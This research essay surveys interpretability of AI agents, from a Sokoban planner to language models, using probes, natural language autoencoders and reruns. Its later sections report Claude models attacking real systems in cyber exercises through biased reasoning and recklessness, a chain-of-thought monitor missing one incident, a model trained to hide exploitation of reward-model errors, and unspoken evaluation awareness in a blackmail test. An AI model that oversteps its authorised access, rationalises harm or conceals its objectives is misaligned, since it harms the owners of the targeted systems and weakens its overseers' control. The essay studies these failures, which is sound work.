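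This observation about the maze mouse is helpful, but it places the motive outside the network that interpretability researchers study. The definition is more useful for networks that can learn during an episode. A researcher would look in such a network's weights for a representation of what each action does, then check whether new evidence updates it and whether the agent's choices change accordingly. The small transformer that sorted objects into buckets adapts in a similar way when it tries one rule and switches after the game rejects its move.

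### The form of a goal and its meaning

Several of these disputes look different if we separate how an agent stores a goal from the behaviour the goal favours. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow this distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they argue, rewards are syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and its meaning comes from how the whole reward function ranks policies from better to worse. On this view, potential-based shaping rewrites a goal without changing its meaning.

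This seems the right answer to the corridor puzzle for an agent that plans perfectly, but it is less satisfactory for a limited one. With the original reward, a mouse that considers only the immediate reward of its next move goes from B to G, which gives 1. With the shaped reward, it stays at B forever, because staying gives −0.5, while entering G gives −4 and going back gives −5. Real networks also have limited computation, so the form of a goal could likewise affect what they do.

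The form of a reward function also limits which goals it can express. Ordinary reward functions depend only on the current step, and Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 theorem showing that no such function can express certain preferences. For example, an agent might pass through two rooms and turn left or right in each, where the acceptable policies are those that turn the same way in both. The return is the sum of a reward for the first turn and a reward for the second. The returns of the two consistent policies therefore add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies can't both be better than both of the others. A researcher who searched a network for a table of rewards would miss a preference for consistency.

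Abel and Ho's distinction suggests that interpretability researchers have two separate jobs. One is to find the form in which the network stores a goal, and the other is to work out which behaviour that form favours when combined with the rest of the network. Finding a stored number does only the first job. In the corridor, a mouse with a stored −4 for entering G could always go there or never go there, depending on the planner and the other numbers.

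They also describe a test from animal research that bears on the second job. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was probably seeking the water, whereas if it keeps going there, it was probably acting from habit. The equivalent for a frozen network would be to edit its record of what it will find at the end of a route and see whether it still takes that route.

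### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

The Sokoban agent is a good test of these accounts because so much of its mechanism is known. Taufeeque and colleagues say it shows that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They set aside an earlier candidate, transformers that seem to perform linear regression internally, because linear regression isn't agentic behaviour. They also claim that the agent has a learned value function that differs from its training reward, though in harmless ways.

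Taufeeque and colleagues match parts of the network to the four parts a search algorithm needs: a way to represent states, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The evidence for the model of actions is good, because the plan extension kernels encode where a push will move a box. The network also clearly builds routes and drops some of them.

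The value function is the weakest match. Activations in the path channels resemble one in that they strengthen or weaken whole routes, and the strongest route wins. But in the comparison algorithms, the final choice depends on an estimate of how good each outcome is. A*, a standard route-finding method, uses the actual length of the path, whereas the strength of a route in the Sokoban network depends largely on how soon its pieces connect.

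If the missing penalty of 0.1 per step were the only discrepancy, it would be poor evidence of a different objective, because a network could leave out the penalty and still have an equivalent goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a prize of 10 for finishing favour exactly the same behaviour as no penalty and a prize of 10.9. Finishing in three steps is worth 7.83 under the first reward and 8.83 under the second, and the difference is 1 for any number of steps. The two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 in every state before the end.

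However, the agent also chose the longer of two routes when the researchers gave that route a head start. Rewards equivalent to the training reward can't explain this, because they all rank the shorter route higher when the two are otherwise equal.

Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the network really values a nearly complete plan over a short one. Their experiment fits another description equally well, in which the agent's objective does favour short routes and its planner finds them by choosing whichever route it completes first. On this description, the method failed here because the researchers had altered the agent's memory. This is another case of the planner–reward split, since the mechanism fully explains the choice but leaves open whether it reflects an unusual preference or a planning error.

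The planning error seems to me a slightly better reading of the evidence, because no one has yet found anything in the network that scores nearness to completion separately from the race itself.

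## Language-model agents and what can be read inside them

The Sokoban agent, like other game agents, left no written reasons for its actions, so researchers had to infer from its activations why it took the longer route. Many of today's agents are language models, which write pages of reasoning before they act. But the written reasons can be incomplete or wrong, and much recent interpretability work tries to find out when they are.

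### How they differ from game agents

The maze network started from random weights and learned everything from reward. A language-model agent starts as a network trained to predict a vast amount of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the network. Its policy still gives a probability for each action, but each action is a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The observation is all the text so far, including what the agent has written. Researchers call the agent's written reasoning its *chain of thought*. Some tokens form commands to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the results are added to the text.

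The chain of thought serves partly as memory. The Sokoban agent could only carry a plan forward in its activations, while a language model can write its plan down and reread it later. Some of the computation can therefore be read in the text. The rest happens in the layers that produce each token, and none of it has to appear in the text.

Pretraining on text also makes new motives possible. A language model's training data describes rewards, graders and safety tests, so the model may predict how someone will score its answer and act on that prediction. The maze mouse never received its reward as an input and had no way to learn what a reward was.

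### What reinforcement learning changes inside

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of open language models with about 7 billion weights each. Each pair had one model from before a final round of training and one from after it. They treated each model as a graph in which every block passes its output to all later blocks, and used a version of attribution patching to estimate how much cutting each connection would change the model's loss on the opening part of its own answer to a mathematics problem. They kept only problems that both models in a pair had solved, with answers of similar length.

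These are the changes for three of the pairs on one set of problems, using the first tenth of an average answer:

| Model | Final training | Average strength of connections | Evenness (entropy) | Dominance of a few connections (kurtosis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +19% | +44% | −38% |
| Mistral | PPO | +14% | +48% | −32% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | −16% | −11% |

GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples several answers to the same problem and scores each against the others. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO and GRPO activate more internal pathways and spread the signal more evenly, while DPO has weaker or inconsistent effects.

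One exception to the pattern is DeepSeek-Math, where the average strength fell slightly on a second set of problems for three of the four answer lengths. The comparison with DPO is also hard to interpret, because only one pair used DPO and that pair was a different model from the others. Estimates based on gradients can also be poor, as the earlier comparisons with exact patching showed. Even if the result holds, it describes only how much of the network takes part, not what any part computes. A network whose computation is spread more evenly is probably also harder to explain with a small circuit.

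### Decoding a language model's map and plans

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's moves make sense given what it represents about its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and chose one move at a time.

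GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to favour one corner as the maze mouse did. But when the grid contained a key and no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent also collected useless keys, but it had learned to do so from reward. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training to associate keys with progress in games.

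To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before it began reasoning. Each probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted what was in that square. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a small neural network for 75.7%. The decoded maps marked several squares near the goal as the goal and left out many walls. Accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward.

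The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the decoded one. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from the model not pursuing the goal. This is a sensible way to separate a mistaken belief from a different aim, but the evidence is weak. Averaged over grid sizes, the real grid accounted for 86.9% of the model's moves and the decoded map for only 82.5%. Some matches must also occur by chance. The 57.9% average covers a range from 88.4% on grids with few walls, where two moves are often equally good, to 37.4% in mazes without loops, where only one move is best.

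A separate decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5% using activations from before it. For longer sequences, the earlier activations worked better, but the decoder got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because an agent crossing a grid often repeats its last move and rarely turns back.

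In preliminary patching experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching one layer at the kind of position where the probes had decoded the map didn't change the moves. So the model has this information, but nobody has shown that it uses the decoded map to choose its moves the way the Sokoban agent uses its path channels.

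### Turning activations into sentences

A probe needs a list of concepts, and someone has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe activations directly in words.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives a list of activations h from one layer at one token. The researchers insert h into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it. The second model, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and produces its own list of activations, ĥ. Training tries to minimise

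loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward, so it is a policy whose actions are words. Unprepared copies wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text.

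The measure of success was the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captured, which rose from 30–40% after the preparation to 60–80% at the end of training. This is impressive for a few sentences, but it leaves out at least 20% of the variance, and a sparse autoencoder that left out only 0.1% still stalled OpenVLA's robot arm.

The descriptions can suggest why a model behaves in a puzzling way. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers think Claude registered the discrepancy but had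 not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of sparse autoencoder features also found that the earlier answer influenced Claude's response more than the tool's result did.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

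NLAs also allow experiments. In one, the researchers told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activations at one token. Claude gave odd numbers much more often after this change, and a random change of similar size had less effect.

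This resembles the test in which experimenters move a rat's water. The edit changed Claude's record of what it would get for choosing an even number, and its choice changed too, which suggests it had been choosing even numbers for the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public API.

### Why a fluent description may be false

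The training does not reward the verbaliser for true descriptions. The reward is high when the reconstructor can recover the activations from the description, and a false statement on the right subject can help with that. For one text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The name could still have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the subject was Korean historical records.

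Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the original texts. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate, which further training hardly changed.

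All of these checks concern what was in the text, which a researcher can look up. Claims about what the model suspected or intended can't be checked in the same way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain, whereas a linear probe is too simple to do this. The researchers had also worried that the two models might use a private code, but they found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

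The verbaliser also takes too much compute to be practical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Agents' transcripts are often longer than that. Anthropic also uses the Jacobian lens, which takes less compute and reads concepts from a layer with a single linear map based on average gradients. An improved version from October 2026 gives less weight to activations that produce poor readings, and it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

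### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Safety tests are useful only if the agent behaves in them as it would elsewhere. In one well-known test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA descriptions included the thought that the scenario felt "constructed" and designed to manipulate it. If Claude behaved well because it suspected a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office.

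To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the models never wrote that they suspected an evaluation. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

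The researchers can't check these figures against what Claude believed, but they showed that the measure moves in the expected direction. It rose when they steered Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered them away from it. Rewriting the tests to look more like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

The exact percentages mean little, because a transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is positive. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, its figure was lower than the one from the written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the passage where Claude mentioned its suspicion. Even a correct reading shows only that the model represented the idea of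 a test. Another experiment is needed to find out whether this changed the model's decision.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can test these tools more strictly on a model that they have trained to have a known objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) did this with a model trained on fictional research papers about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. These errors included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

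Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it. Extra access can therefore be decisive, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the network, so it is unclear how much the internals alone contributed.

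Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They trained a similar model to exploit 47 of 52 invented errors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit it. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Auditors with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data. In a typical success, the auditor noticed an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them, and they didn't reliably help the auditor.

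The NLA helped auditors find the cause of the odd habits, but not more of the habits themselves. It also added nothing when auditors could search the pretraining data alone, since a search for "reward model" found the fictional papers almost at once. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

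This hidden objective is also unusually easy to put into words, because the model had read documents that named and explained it. The verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it had the same knowledge. A motive that forms through many small adjustments during reward training may have no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a similar worry, that a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

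### The reasons behind real misbehaviour

Several Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning.

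Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that explanation and accepted that the company should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. An interim statement in August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, had already blamed "motivated reasoning". The September assessment calls this problem *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and adds a second problem, *recklessness*, which is a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

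In the most informative experiments, researchers worked with the transcript rather than the activations. They restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence in its context, and checked whether it acted differently.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Stronger signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
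| Internal research model | It was simulated, until it realised otherwise and stopped | It usually carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised this |

If Mythos 5 was attacking only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. The added clues did make it more likely to acknowledge possible harm in the real world, yet it continued. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its commands one at a time, without the history, they were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Both findings count against the explanation that the belief was sincere but too firmly held for the clues to shift. The belief still mattered to some degree, since clear proof against it did stop the model.

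Anthropic also examined the models' activations. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than it was. They also weakly suggested that the research model was rationalising the evidence in order to continue. The main conclusions therefore don't depend on the interpretability work, and the claims based on reruns are the firmest.

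Asking the models for their reasons was less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. An AI monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

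Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that reward was not directly reinforcing them.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

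A similar question arose from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 cybersecurity runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and an investigation by AISI (2026) both examined why the model did this. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. The two explanations imply different behaviour in real use.

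Anthropic's September assessment covers its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the incidents separately. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

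### Useful tools or full understanding

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose those where interpretability has an advantage, and measure progress with experiments. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests, a problem on which researchers can make progress without knowing the model's whole algorithm.

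Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is that investigations of real misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

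In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for continuing to pursue full reverse engineering. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as whether a model is well-meaning or scheming. Future systems may also be very different from today's, and researchers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao cites OpenAI's sparse language models, which have simpler circuits, as a sign of progress. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that, during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's claim that neurons are already legible.

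The pragmatic case is currently stronger for explaining a particular decision. NLAs and reruns have produced specific, testable ideas about why large models acted as they did, and nobody has a circuit-level account of a comparable decision. But an NLA describes only what a model represents at one point, and can't show what algorithm the model is running. Researchers knew how the Sokoban agent's routes grow and compete, so they predicted that a head start would make it take a longer route. A description of the agent's current plan would have given them little reason to try the experiment. Gaining that knowledge required a channel-by-channel study of a network far smaller than any of these language models.
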